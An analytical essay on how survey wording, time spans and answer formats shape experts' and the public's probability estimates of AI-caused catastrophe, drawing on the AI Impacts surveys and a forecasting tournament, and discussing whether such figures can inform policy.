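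| Forecasters | Within three months | Within six months | Six-month benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

If the risk stays constant, the ordinary forecasters' three-month answer of 40% implies a six-month answer of 1 − 0.60² = 64%, but they gave 41%. The superforecasters' three-month answer of 15% implies 1 − 0.85² = 28%. They came closer, at 24%, although none of them had seen both periods.

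The risk need not be constant, since a regime that survives a crisis may be safer afterwards. The superforecasters' answers imply that if Assad lasted three months, the chance of his falling in the next three would be 9/85, or about 11%, down from 15% in the first three, which is reasonable. The same calculation for ordinary forecasters gives 1/60, or less than 2%, down from 40%. It is hard to see why the danger would almost disappear after three months, so neglect of the time span is the better explanation.

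This example exaggerates the usual difference. On other questions in the same research, ordinary forecasters responded too weakly to the time span but did not ignore it. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists sensitivity to region, time and quantity among the skills that superforecasters acquired during the tournaments. Superforecasters were the most accurate 2% of thousands of participants, and they worked in teams that shared information and reviewed their past mistakes. AI researchers know far more about AI, but their work gives them little of this kind of practice, so many of them probably respond to time spans more like the ordinary forecasters.

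### What the 100-year question should have shown

The constant-risk benchmark cannot apply to the broad question. It has no time limit, and any constant yearly risk, however small, adds up to near certainty over a long enough period. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance of ever happening must expect the yearly risk to fall towards zero eventually, perhaps because people learn to build safe systems or because the dangerous transition happens only once. What matters is how much of the total risk falls within the next century:

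100-year answer = broad answer × share of the risk that falls within 100 years

If the 5% were spread evenly over the next 1,000 years, about a tenth of it would fall in the first century, so the 100-year estimate should be about 0.5%. But most arguments about AI catastrophe concern what happens when machines become more capable than people. If the danger is concentrated around that time, the share of the risk that falls in the first century depends mainly on whether such machines arrive by then.

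The survey's own forecasts provide a rough estimate. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which was 24 years away. A constant yearly chance of arrival that reaches 50% after 24 years fits both dates well, since it gives 11% by 2027. Extending it to 100 years gives

1 − 0.5^(100/24) = 94%

If any catastrophe came immediately after the machines arrived, answers to the 100-year question should therefore have averaged about 6% lower than answers to the broad question. The means were 14.4% and 16.2%, so the answers were about 11% lower. A delay between arrival and catastrophe would account for the rest. If the delay were 20 years, the machines would have to arrive within 80 years for the catastrophe to happen within 100. The share would then be 90% and the expected mean 14.6%, very close to the survey's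 14.4%.

That agreement is partly luck, because the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.76 to 1.01, given the number of respondents and the spread of their answers. The calculation also assumes a smooth curve through two published dates, but the survey's combined forecast averages many individual curves, and a few people who expect very late arrival could lower the share. The share depends on the format of the arrival question too. People who gave probabilities for fixed years put the halfway point 34 years away, which makes the share 87%, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away, which makes the share 98%.

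A more serious complication is that the item would be good evidence of neglect if the danger began only when AI could automate all occupations. The forecast for that reached 10% in 2037 and 50% only in 2116. With the same kind of curve, just 53% of arrivals fall within the century, so the mean answer to the 100-year question should then have been about 8.5%, far below the observed 14.4%. But AI could cause a catastrophe before it could replace every surgeon and truck driver, so the forecast for tasks gives the more plausible date for the start of the danger. Even that date may be too late, because people could use less capable systems to design a pandemic.

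Respondents may also have assumed a time limit when they answered the broad question. Few people think about the year 3000 when a survey asks them about "future AI advances", and someone who pictures the next several decades would give the same answer with or without a 100-year limit. The published 5% would then be an estimate for an unstated period, which makes it a problem to quote as the risk for all time, but respondents would not have ignored a limit they had read.

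The 100-year item is therefore very weak evidence of extension neglect. Complete neglect predicts a ratio of 1, and a researcher who carefully accounted for the limit could well arrive at 0.94. The data are compatible with both. If anything, they are slight evidence against complete neglect, because the share of people who answered 10% or more was clearly lower with the limit than without it.

### Time spans that would give a real test

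A 100-year limit was a poor choice for detecting neglect because it excludes so little of the risk. With a broad mean of 16.2%, the forecast for tasks predicts a drop of only 0.9 percentage points. The standard error of the comparison was 1.07 points, so the survey could not have distinguished a correct response from no response. Doing so reliably would have required about 10,000 people per version.

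Shorter periods would make the predictions much easier to tell apart. The table shows the expected mean answers under several assumptions, if the mean for the broad question stayed at 16.2%.

| Assumption | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete neglect of the period | 16.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Catastrophe on arrival, forecast for tasks | 4.1% | 9.4% | 15.3% |
| Catastrophe 20 years after arrival, forecast for tasks | 0% | 4.1% | 14.6% |
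| Catastrophe on arrival, forecast for occupations | 1.2% | 3.2% | 8.5% |
| Constant yearly risk that reaches 14.4% in 100 years | 1.5% | 4.6% | 14.4% |

A 10-year question is the best test of neglect. Even the highest prediction that takes account of time is 12 percentage points below the broad mean, a gap more than ten times the standard error for a survey the size of the 2023 one. A mean of 12% or 13% would be hard to explain except by neglect or by a belief that AI is about to become dangerous, which answers to the arrival question would show. The 30-year question better distinguishes beliefs about when the danger comes, since the predictions for it range from about 3% to 9%. The 100-year question is useful as an upper reference point.

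A test of neglect should ask separate groups about the different periods, as in the Assad study. Each person's own forecast of when advanced AI will arrive would be a better benchmark than the group's, because someone who expects it in 2035 has good reason to give similar answers for 30 and 100 years, while someone who expects it in 2090 does not.

### Estimates by date in the forecasting tournament

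In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same people gave forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The medians Hadshar reports for catastrophe rise steeply with time. The last two columns of the table show what the 2030 and 2050 figures would be if the risk up to 2100 were spread evenly over the 78 years from the end of 2022.

| Cause and forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Even spread, by 2030 | Even spread, by 2050 |
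|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.22% | 0.77% |
| AI, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Nuclear, superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.42% | 1.5% |
| Non-anthropogenic, superforecasters | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.0051% | 0.018% |

The estimates for AI respond strongly to the time span. The superforecasters' figure is about 200 times higher for 2100 than for 2030, and the experts' is 34 times higher, although the period is only about ten times longer. Both groups evidently thought that AI would become more dangerous. Dividing the increases by the number of years gives a rough yearly risk, which for superforecasters rises from about 0.001% before 2030 to 0.036% between 2030 and 2050, then falls slightly to 0.028%. The experts' yearly figures are higher but rise and fall in the same way. We would expect this pattern if forecasters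 associate the danger with the arrival of advanced AI and think it may arrive before the middle of the century.

Asteroids and other natural causes allow a stricter check, because their yearly risk has little reason to change. The forecast risk by 2100 was 19 times the forecast risk by 2030, about twice the ratio that a constant yearly risk would produce. Extension neglect would have made the ratio too small. The excess may be mostly imprecision in estimating such tiny probabilities.

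Forecasters also gave lower probabilities to larger catastrophes. For AI by 2100, the experts' median was 12% for the death of a tenth of humanity and 3% for extinction, while the superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. Probability theory requires only that the larger harm be no more probable than the smaller one, so there is no benchmark for how large the difference should be.

Participants had months to check their forecasts, and they also saw all the dates together. Kahneman would regard this as a poor way to study intuition, because people who see a list of dates can tell that time matters, but that hint is an advantage for anyone who wants good estimates.

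Some participants reported mistakes even under these conditions. One recalled "a shocking number of really dumb answers", including forecasts that gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. Another reported equally baffling answers. These are anecdotes from online discussions, with no count of the forecasters involved, and a few such answers would barely affect a median. The anecdotes are believable, though, because about 7% of participants in the 2023 AI survey also gave lower probabilities for longer periods.

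Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even sophisticated forecasters do not naturally make logically consistent forecasts across different time spans. For example, someone might consider war within the next three years less likely than war in the separate years. They proposed training people in simulated worlds, some of which return to stable trends while others change exponentially. This could teach forecasters to ask how a risk develops over time, a habit that matters more for AI than memorising the constant-risk formula.

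A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can fully substitute for human labour, had arrived by 2070, and to estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. The median rose from 1% to 3% among 78 superforecasters, but only from 6% to 7% among 23 experts. If AGI arrived in 2050 and the yearly risk stayed constant afterwards, the extra century would triple the length of exposure, and the figures for 2200 should be about 3% for superforecasters and 17% for experts.

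The superforecasters' answers match that benchmark, while the experts' are far below it. The experts may still have taken the extra century into account, because a small increase is coherent if they think humanity will either lose control soon after AGI arrives or have little to fear from it later. For someone with that view, the survey's 100-year limit should make little difference as long as AGI comes early enough. The limit should substantially lower the answer of someone with the superforecasters' view, because most of the risk they see up to 2200 comes after 2100.

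Forecasters' records so far do not help decide between these views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. The next questions resolve in 2030, but the absence of an AI catastrophe by then would provide very little evidence, because the superforecasters' median implies a 99.99% chance of that outcome and the experts' implies 99.65%.

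## How the answer format moves estimates of rare events

When people think human extinction is very unlikely, the probability they give can depend heavily on how a survey asks for it. The most extreme example comes from a side study to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which members of the public estimated the same risks in two formats. Their median answers differed by a factor of more than 500,000.

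### Percentages and odds

The tournament's organisers recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, and asked them for the probability of several catastrophes by 2100. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, reports that the graduates' answers at first fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger wondered whether the institute could have saved itself trouble by just asking "random people on the internet".

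The institute went back to the same pool of people with a new version. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in X in the phrase "1-in-X chance" for each risk.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Graduates, percentage | Graduates, 1 in X | Ratio of the graduates' answers |
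|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both gaps are nearly six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). But AI's share of the total risk changed little, from two fifths when people answered in percentages to half when they answered in odds. In both formats the narrower event had the lower median, as monotonicity requires. A format can greatly distort the level of people's answers and still leave comparisons between them roughly intact. The broad question and the control question in the AI survey had the same format, so the format alone cannot explain why answers to the control question were higher.

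The lower figures are not necessarily more accurate. If the risk were constant, a 1-in-15-million chance of extinction over 78 years would mean an average wait of more than a billion years, which is longer than animals have existed. The superforecasters' median for extinction from natural causes alone was about 650 times as high. But people often use percentages loosely. Karger recalls a podcast on which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

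### Separating the examples from the format

The second survey introduced the odds format and the examples together, so it cannot show which of them lowered the answers. Respondents had also already answered in percentages, and some may have taken the new question as a hint that their first answers were too high.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about why the estimates changed. One blamed the format, arguing that people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections, so "1 in a thousand" sounds high and "0.1%" sounds low. Another thought a list of very rare events would have a larger effect than the format.

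An experiment could settle this by giving each version to a separate random group:

| Answer format | No examples | Common events only | Rare events included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Original survey (AI: 2%) | New | New |
| 1 in X | New | New | Second survey (AI: 1 in 30 million) |

The examples would have to match the answer format, so people answering in percentages would read that lightning kills 0.0003% of people. These people should give tiny percentages if the examples cause the low estimates. If the format causes them, people answering in odds should give tiny odds even without examples. The middle column, which one of the institute's readers suggested for the odds format, would stop at events such as dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If answers bunched near 1 in 100, that would suggest people treat the range of the examples as the range of sensible answers.

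Karger has some evidence for that last possibility. When the institute removed the rarest examples and asked again, several respondents took their estimate from the list by choosing the lowest number left on it. They may have had no idea how small that number was, or they may have meant that the risk was as low as possible.

Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked the host how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. The host guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This was only one person answering one question, and Karger does not know whether examples help on average. But it shows that a reference point can inform an estimate as well as anchor it, if the person knows something about how the two risks compare. People may know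 enough to compare stings with lightning, but few can say whether AI is more or less likely to cause extinction than a given baby is to become president.

### The search for a replication

No full replication appears to exist. In October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers, wrote in AI Impacts' FAQ that to her knowledge only one study had observed the effect. At the time of the interview, Karger had not tried the odds version on superforecasters or experts. The Forecasting Research Institute had said in September 2023 that it planned to research better ways to elicit low probabilities, and its collaborator Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on events whose true probabilities are known. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others.

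An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be very large. If the odds format lowered the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of AI extinction by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, the estimates would be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000.

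Working in percentages, the superforecasters also gave a median of only 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030. They were evidently willing to write very small percentages when they believed them, so their 0.38% for AI is probably not just the smallest number that came to mind.

### Too little room below 1%

Many people use only whole numbers when they answer on a percentage scale. This leaves them no answer between 0% and 1%, the range where someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely needs the most detail.

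Suppose a researcher believes that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 0.4%, of one through loss of control 0.2%, and of one through loss of control within 30 years 0.02%. The largest is 20 times the smallest, but rounded to whole percentages all three become 0%, or 1% if the researcher is reluctant to call anything impossible. If the mention of losing control makes zero feel too strong for one question but not for another, the researcher may write 1% for the narrower event and 0% for the broader one. The rounding error would then be several times the real difference. In odds, the same beliefs are 1 in 250, 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000, which are easy to tell apart.

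The odds format, by contrast, is too coarse for high probabilities. If the X in "1 in X" has to be a whole number, respondents can't give an answer between 1 in 1 and 1 in 2, so a person who believes the probability is 80% has to choose between 100% and 50%. This would matter in the AI survey, where a substantial minority gave high answers.

The AI survey did not require whole numbers, so any respondents who limited themselves to whole numbers did so out of habit. But data cleaning may have removed a few very low answers. Grace and colleagues changed entries such as "<20" to 20, and the same rule would turn "<1" into 1.

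Grace concedes that many people who answered 0% or 1% might have meant a tiny fraction of a percent. She correctly notes that this wouldn't affect the median and would barely affect the mean. If a quarter of respondents wrote 1% but meant one in a million, correcting their answers would lower the mean by only 0.25 percentage points. But it would lower the geometric mean to a tenth of its value, because the geometric mean depends on ratios and is therefore sensitive to the lowest answers.

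### Whether 5% could mean one in a million

Critics of the survey suspect that researchers who wrote 5% also meant something minuscule. Grace first replies that a person who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5. This is a good answer to the claim that 5% is a tiny number rounded up, but it doesn't address people who never had a number in mind and use 5% to mean "unlikely". The graduates' median for extinction from any cause was also 5%, and their next median was 1 in 15 million.

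She then argues that the rest of the distribution is hard to explain if 5% means less than 1%. Many researchers gave answers such as 10% and 50%, and it would be strange if these were also confused attempts to enter tiny numbers. It would be equally strange if these higher answers were sincere but almost nobody sincerely believed anything near 5%.

This protects the mean much better than the median. In 2023, about 53% of the people who received the broad question answered below 10%. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all of them meant practically zero. If their answers averaged 5% at most, they contributed no more than 2.7 percentage points to the mean of 16.2%, so the corrected mean would still be above 13%. The median would fall to practically zero. On the control question, where slightly more than half answered 10% or higher, the median would stay at 10%. Aிpopulation is unlikely to split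 this sharply between people who dismiss the risk and people who take it seriously, but the possibility isn't absurd, and the survey's median for the broad question would describe such a population badly.

Grace also argues that the effect in the graduates was extreme and surprising, and that even if it were widespread, answers given as odds would not necessarily be more reliable. Both points are fair, and the billion-year wait supports the second. But the lack of a replication leaves the question open, because nobody seems to have run the test on AI researchers and found no effect. Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2023 survey acknowledges that something similar "might apply at some scale" to their participants, although expertise and quantitative training might reduce it.

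Her last argument is that people who think more about a risk will eventually come across other rare events. If comparing the risk with those events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI should give much lower estimates, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones. This is useful evidence that reflection doesn't lower the estimates. However, some people may think about AI so much because they worry about it, which would hide a downward effect of reflection. Everyone in the comparison also answered in percentages, and years of reading about AI doesn't necessarily involve practice at telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 1 million.

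The worry about answer format is therefore much stronger for answers of 0% and 1% than for the survey as a whole. Even drastic corrections to the low answers can leave the researchers' mean nearly unchanged. Only asking the question in a second format could show how many of the researchers near the median hold a considered belief of about 5%.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

A smaller format effect has appeared in every edition of the researcher survey from 2016 to 2023. Respondents expect AI milestones sooner when they are given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years away each one is than when they are given fixed periods and asked for the probability of each milestone within them. In 2023, the estimated time until a 50% chance that all tasks are automated was 17 years with the first format and 34 years with the second.

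Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. One possible cause of the difference between them is that people respond weakly to the length of the period, as in the forecasts about Assad. Suppose someone would on reflection give probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80% for 10, 20 and 40 years (40 was the longest period in this question). If the period makes too little difference to them, they might answer 30%, 45% and 60% instead. Drawing a straight line between the last two answers moves the 50% point from 20 years to about 27. In the other format, which asks for dates, the same weak response would bring the three dates closer together but would not necessarily move the middle one.

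The effect does not always appear. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system with subjective experience would exist. Some gave probabilities for fixed dates and others gave dates for fixed probabilities, with no significant difference between the two formats (p = 0.88). The AI researchers' raw medians still differed in the usual direction. Those given fixed dates put the chance at 70% by 2100, while those given fixed probabilities named 2100 as the date for 90%. But the fixed-probability version did not let people answer "never", which may have made its forecasts too early.

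That restriction would make the question unworkable for catastrophic risks. Someone who puts the total risk at 5% can't give a date by which it reaches 10%, let alone 50%. A fixed-probability version would need much lower thresholds, such as 1%, and a way to answer that the risk never gets that high.

Fixed probabilities may have other advantages. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares two formats on 36 forecasting questions. People either gave values for five fixed probabilities or divided their probability among five preset ranges. Scores from the fixed-probability format were considerably more consistent from question to question, so they distinguished better between skilled and unskilled forecasters. But a format with consistent scores can still produce biased estimates, and rare catastrophes are harder to estimate than ordinary quantities.

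### Seven ranges at a Harvard event

Some surveys ask people to choose a range instead of writing a number. In March 2026, people at a Harvard University talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answered the broad question with one of seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

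Six of the seven ranges lie above 5%, the median estimate among AI researchers. Someone who believes the risk is 1 in 30 million has to choose "under 5%", which the analysis counts as 2.5%, or 750,000 times what they believe. The 5–20% range would also have hidden the reversal, because it contains the medians for both the broad question and the control question.

The layout of the ranges may have influenced the audience too. If people had picked ranges at random, we would expect a mean of 50%, with 57% choosing 40% or higher. The actual figures before the talk were 50.5% and 57%. After the talk, 61% chose the same range again, compared with the 14% expected from random picking, so the match doesn't mean that people guessed. But the averages are also what we would expect if people had no shared view and were spread evenly across whatever ranges they were given.

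The scoring alone cannot explain why this audience's mean was so far above the AI researchers' 16.2%. Even if everyone's true answer lay at the bottom of their chosen range, the mean would be at least 40%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several other differences. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI causing extinction, few of them were AI experts, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. The Harvard question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The answer is therefore a conditional probability, which should be higher than the unconditional estimate of anyone who expects governments to intervene and thinks intervention would help. Measuring the effect of the ranges would require asking half of the same audience to write in their own number.

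## What the published AI risk figures can support

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers several questions about the probability of human extinction or comparably bad outcomes from AI. Of the eight median answers, six were 5% and two were 10%. The surveyors take this agreement as a sign that the result is robust to how they put the question. A sceptic can take it as a sign of insensitivity, because researchers may be reporting one general level of worry about AI whatever the question describes.

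### Robustness or insensitivity

The surveyors have good reasons for their view. They deliberately vary the wording because earlier editions showed that it can affect answers, and the gap of nearly 70 years between the forecasts for all tasks and all occupations shows that their method can detect answers that depend on wording. Nearly all respondents answered both an extinction question and the question about long-run outcomes, and the median probability for the worst long-run outcome was again 5%.

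The sceptic can reply that medians easily match when people answer in round numbers, since few write anything between 5% and 10%. General worry also explains the reversal, which is an unexplained exception on the surveyors' reading. If people report how alarmed they feel, a phrase about losing control of AI should raise their answers even though it narrows the event.

Mellers and colleagues describe two standards for judgments that nobody can check against the truth: consistency (judging similar cases alike) and discrimination (judging different cases differently). Good judges meet both. A doctor who gave every patient a 30% chance of heart failure would be perfectly consistent, but the estimates would be useless because they wouldn't distinguish between patients. In one study they cite, 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure for 45 patients, five of whom appeared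 twice. The two estimates for the same patient were within 10 percentage points of each other 62% of the time.

The three extinction questions test whether respondents are consistent much better than they test whether respondents can distinguish more likely events from less likely ones, because a careful researcher could give all three nearly the same answer. To tell whether respondents are reporting considered beliefs or general worry, surveyors would need to ask about events whose probabilities ought to differ greatly. Only respondents with considered beliefs would then give very different numbers.

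Some respondents have given different probabilities for different time spans and levels of harm. About 300 respondents to the 2023 survey estimated the probability that AI would be vastly better than humans two years and 30 years after it first outperformed them at every task. Grace and colleagues report a median of 10% for two years and 60% for 30 years. Estimates from a panel of AI experts varied even more in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Their median probability of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity ranged from 0.08% by 2030 with slow AI progress to 10% by 2100 with rapid progress. They gave a 62% probability to AI killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion in damage by 2050.

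Answers that range from 0.08% to 62% cannot all come from one level of worry. But the panel considered several dates and scenarios in the same survey, and the 300 researchers probably saw both periods. The results therefore show that experts can distinguish between dates or scenarios when they have several to compare, but not that a researcher who sees only one extinction question takes its date and scenario into account.

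In the 2023 AI survey, the mean for the worst long-run outcome was only about half the mean for the extinction questions, although nearly the same people answered both. The medians matched, so they don't show this difference. If the answers reflected a settled belief or a fixed level of worry, the means should have been closer, unless people thought the questions described very different outcomes.

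### The lower-bound inference

AI Impacts infers its figure of "at least 5%" partly from the answers to the narrower questions, which is valid if researchers obey monotonicity.

The same rule works in the other direction, so anyone who gives a broad event 5% can give a narrower event within it at most 5%. If researchers are coherent, the control question's median implies at least 10% for AI catastrophe in general, while the broad question's median implies at most 5% for loss of control. These inferences conflict, and there is no logical reason to trust one median over the other.

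A researcher who would answer 5% to the broad question and 10% to the control question could resolve the conflict, on noticing it, in two ways. They might raise the broad answer to 10% because the control question reminded them of a danger they had overlooked, or lower the control answer to 5% because they decided a vivid story had led them to overestimate the risk. Inferring "at least 10%" assumes that researchers would raise the broad answer. We can't tell from the survey whether they would, because nobody saw both questions.

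The estimate of "at least 5%" holds under either correction, but only because researchers also gave a median of 5% when asked the broad question directly. The narrower questions add little support, because people who saw the 100-year limit may have ignored it, in which case their 5% just repeats the answer to the broad question.

### The smallest repair

A common way to make probabilities coherent is to find the coherent set closest to the original answers, as Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*. We can apply this to the 2023 means, giving each one weight in proportion to the number of people behind it. If b and c are the repaired means for the broad question and the control question, the task is to minimise

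1,321 × (b − 16.2)² + 661 × (c − 19.4)², with c ≤ b

The closest permitted values are equal, and they lie at the weighted average of the two means:

(1,321 × 16.2 + 661 × 19.4) / 1,982 = 17.3%

The broad mean rises by 1.1 percentage points and the control mean falls by 2.1. The 100-year mean stays at 14.4% because it is already below 17.3%. The same calculation for 2022 gives 18.2%.

The smallest repair has an advantage over changing only one answer. For the imaginary researcher who gave 5% and 10%, the smallest repair changes both answers to 7.5%, which is the closest coherent pair if the two answers get equal weight. The table shows the total squared error of each pair, where lower is better and an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.

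| What happens | Original (5%, 10%) | Both 7.5% | Both 5% | Both 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI catastrophe | 0.0125 | 0.0113 | 0.0050 | 0.0200 |
| AI catastrophe through loss of control | 1.7125 | 1.7113 | 1.8050 | 1.6200 |
| AI catastrophe of another kind | 0.9125 | 0.8613 | 0.9050 | 0.8200 |

Changing both answers to 7.5% is the smallest change that makes them coherent, and by a theorem of Bruno de Finetti it reduces the error whatever happens. Changing only one answer can increase the error. Lowering the control answer to 5% increases it if people lose control of AI, and raising the broad answer to 10% increases it if there is no catastrophe. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* describes experiments in which removing incoherence from each person's forecasts made them more accurate.

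However, the guaranteed gain in accuracy is tiny. If the true risk is one in a million, 7.5% is only slightly less wrong than the original pair, and the same applies to the pooled 17.3%. The repair also assigns zero probability to AI catastrophes that do not involve loss of control, because it changes the answers only enough to satisfy monotonicity. Researchers seem to disagree with that zero, since 73% in the 2023 survey thought that AI helping dangerous groups to make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern.

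Pooling the answers also doesn't settle which median to use. Of everyone who answered the broad question or the control question in 2023, about 48% gave a probability of 10% or more. The combined median is therefore below 10%, and probably 5%, whereas the combined mean lies between the two original means.

### Whether coherent people are more accurate

Another approach gives more weight to people whose answers are coherent. Mellers and colleagues note that most studies had found only a weak link between coherence and accuracy, but Collins and colleagues argue that some of the early studies were too small to detect one. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) found stronger evidence in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*. They developed a questionnaire on the rules of probability, including monotonicity, and people with higher scores made more accurate forecasts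 in three tournaments. The score predicted accuracy better than any other personal characteristic they measured.

Weighting by coherence can also improve a group's average. Karvetski and colleagues' *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) reports improvements of up to 30% over a simple average. Collins and colleagues reanalysed some of the same data, in which 58 students gave probabilities for related statements on 60 topics, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4%. In a second set of experiments, 2,858 people estimated probabilities from statistics about two species of turtle, and the largest reduction was 38.0%.

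In the moon example, coherence helps identify people who know the answer. Someone who is certain it was Armstrong will say 100%, 0% and 100%, which is coherent even if they have never heard of additivity. People who are guessing find it harder to stay coherent, especially when many other questions separate the related statements. Weighting worked better when the researchers separated the statements this way.

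Weighting people by their coherence requires at least two logically related answers from each person, which the AI survey doesn't provide for the extinction questions. Researchers could measure coherence on the milestone forecasts instead, where some participants violated monotonicity. But among the students, coherence on other topics was a poor guide to accuracy on a given topic.

People can also give coherent estimates without knowing anything about the subject. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 50% to every question, and the method sometimes gave them a lot of weight. A researcher who writes 0% for every kind of AI catastrophe is coherent too, so weighting by coherence would favour people who dismiss the risk, whether or not they have thought about it.

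### The dispute over policy

Some critics think governments should not use these figures at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay published by AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases or a reliable model. Insurers, for example, have records of car accidents, and astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases and no agreed model, so Narayanan and Kapoor call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They think a government should be able to explain its reasons to the public before it restricts people's freedom.

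A forecaster could overestimate every rare event without anyone noticing from their record on other questions, because small probabilities have so little effect on the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two hypothetical forecasters, one who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

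This is a strong argument against trusting any particular figure near or below 1%. It is weaker against the higher answers in the AI survey, because a few dozen forecasts would be enough to show that someone who said 20% for events that happen 1% of the time was poorly calibrated. The main difficulty with the higher answers is that skill at forecasting elections or wars may not carry over to forecasting human extinction from AI.

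The unreliability of the estimates does not show that the risk is low. One reader of the essay objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways", and asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. The essay places the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is a view about when governments may limit freedom, and evidence about surveys cannot settle it.

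Other objections concern how the surveyors chose their questions and respondents. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says he declined to take part because many questions took the perspective of people who fear extinction. He doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, objects that the surveyors left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, complains that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The reversal suggests that this problem has no simple remedy, because the control question names a mechanism and received higher answers.

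AI Impacts replies that people had often assumed nobody working in AI worries about extinction, and that the survey disproves this. It also argues that policymakers cannot avoid guessing, because a decision to speed up or regulate a technology already depends on guesses about its effects. But it calls the forecasts rough estimates, and would rather see them prompt further analysis than see governments act on the exact numbers.

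The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people mostly use such estimates to signal that experts consider a risk significant, but they think a plain statement would do this better than a percentage. However, a statement shows only what its signatories think, while a survey of a defined population shows how common the concern is. This holds even if respondents' answers reflect a general level of worry, because that worry is what we want to measure here.

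### Particular uses of the figures

Comparing years is one of the safer uses of these figures when the wording stays the same, because any constant effect of the wording cancels out. The mean for the broad question rose by 0.5 points between 2022 and 2023, with a standard error of 1.9 points, so the data fit anything from a fall of about three points to a rise of about four and rule out only larger changes. But the mean for the worst long-run outcome fell by five points, and the share of people giving it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Evidence for a trend should therefore come from more than one question and allow for the changes in question order and recruitment.

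Comparisons between groups are reasonable if they answered the same questions in the same format at about the same time, as superforecasters and experts did in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Even then, the difference between groups can be smaller than the disagreement within them. The experts' median for AI extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', but the upper quartile of the experts' answers (12%) was 48 times the lower quartile (0.25%). Groups may also differ in what they know. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main concepts of AI safety.

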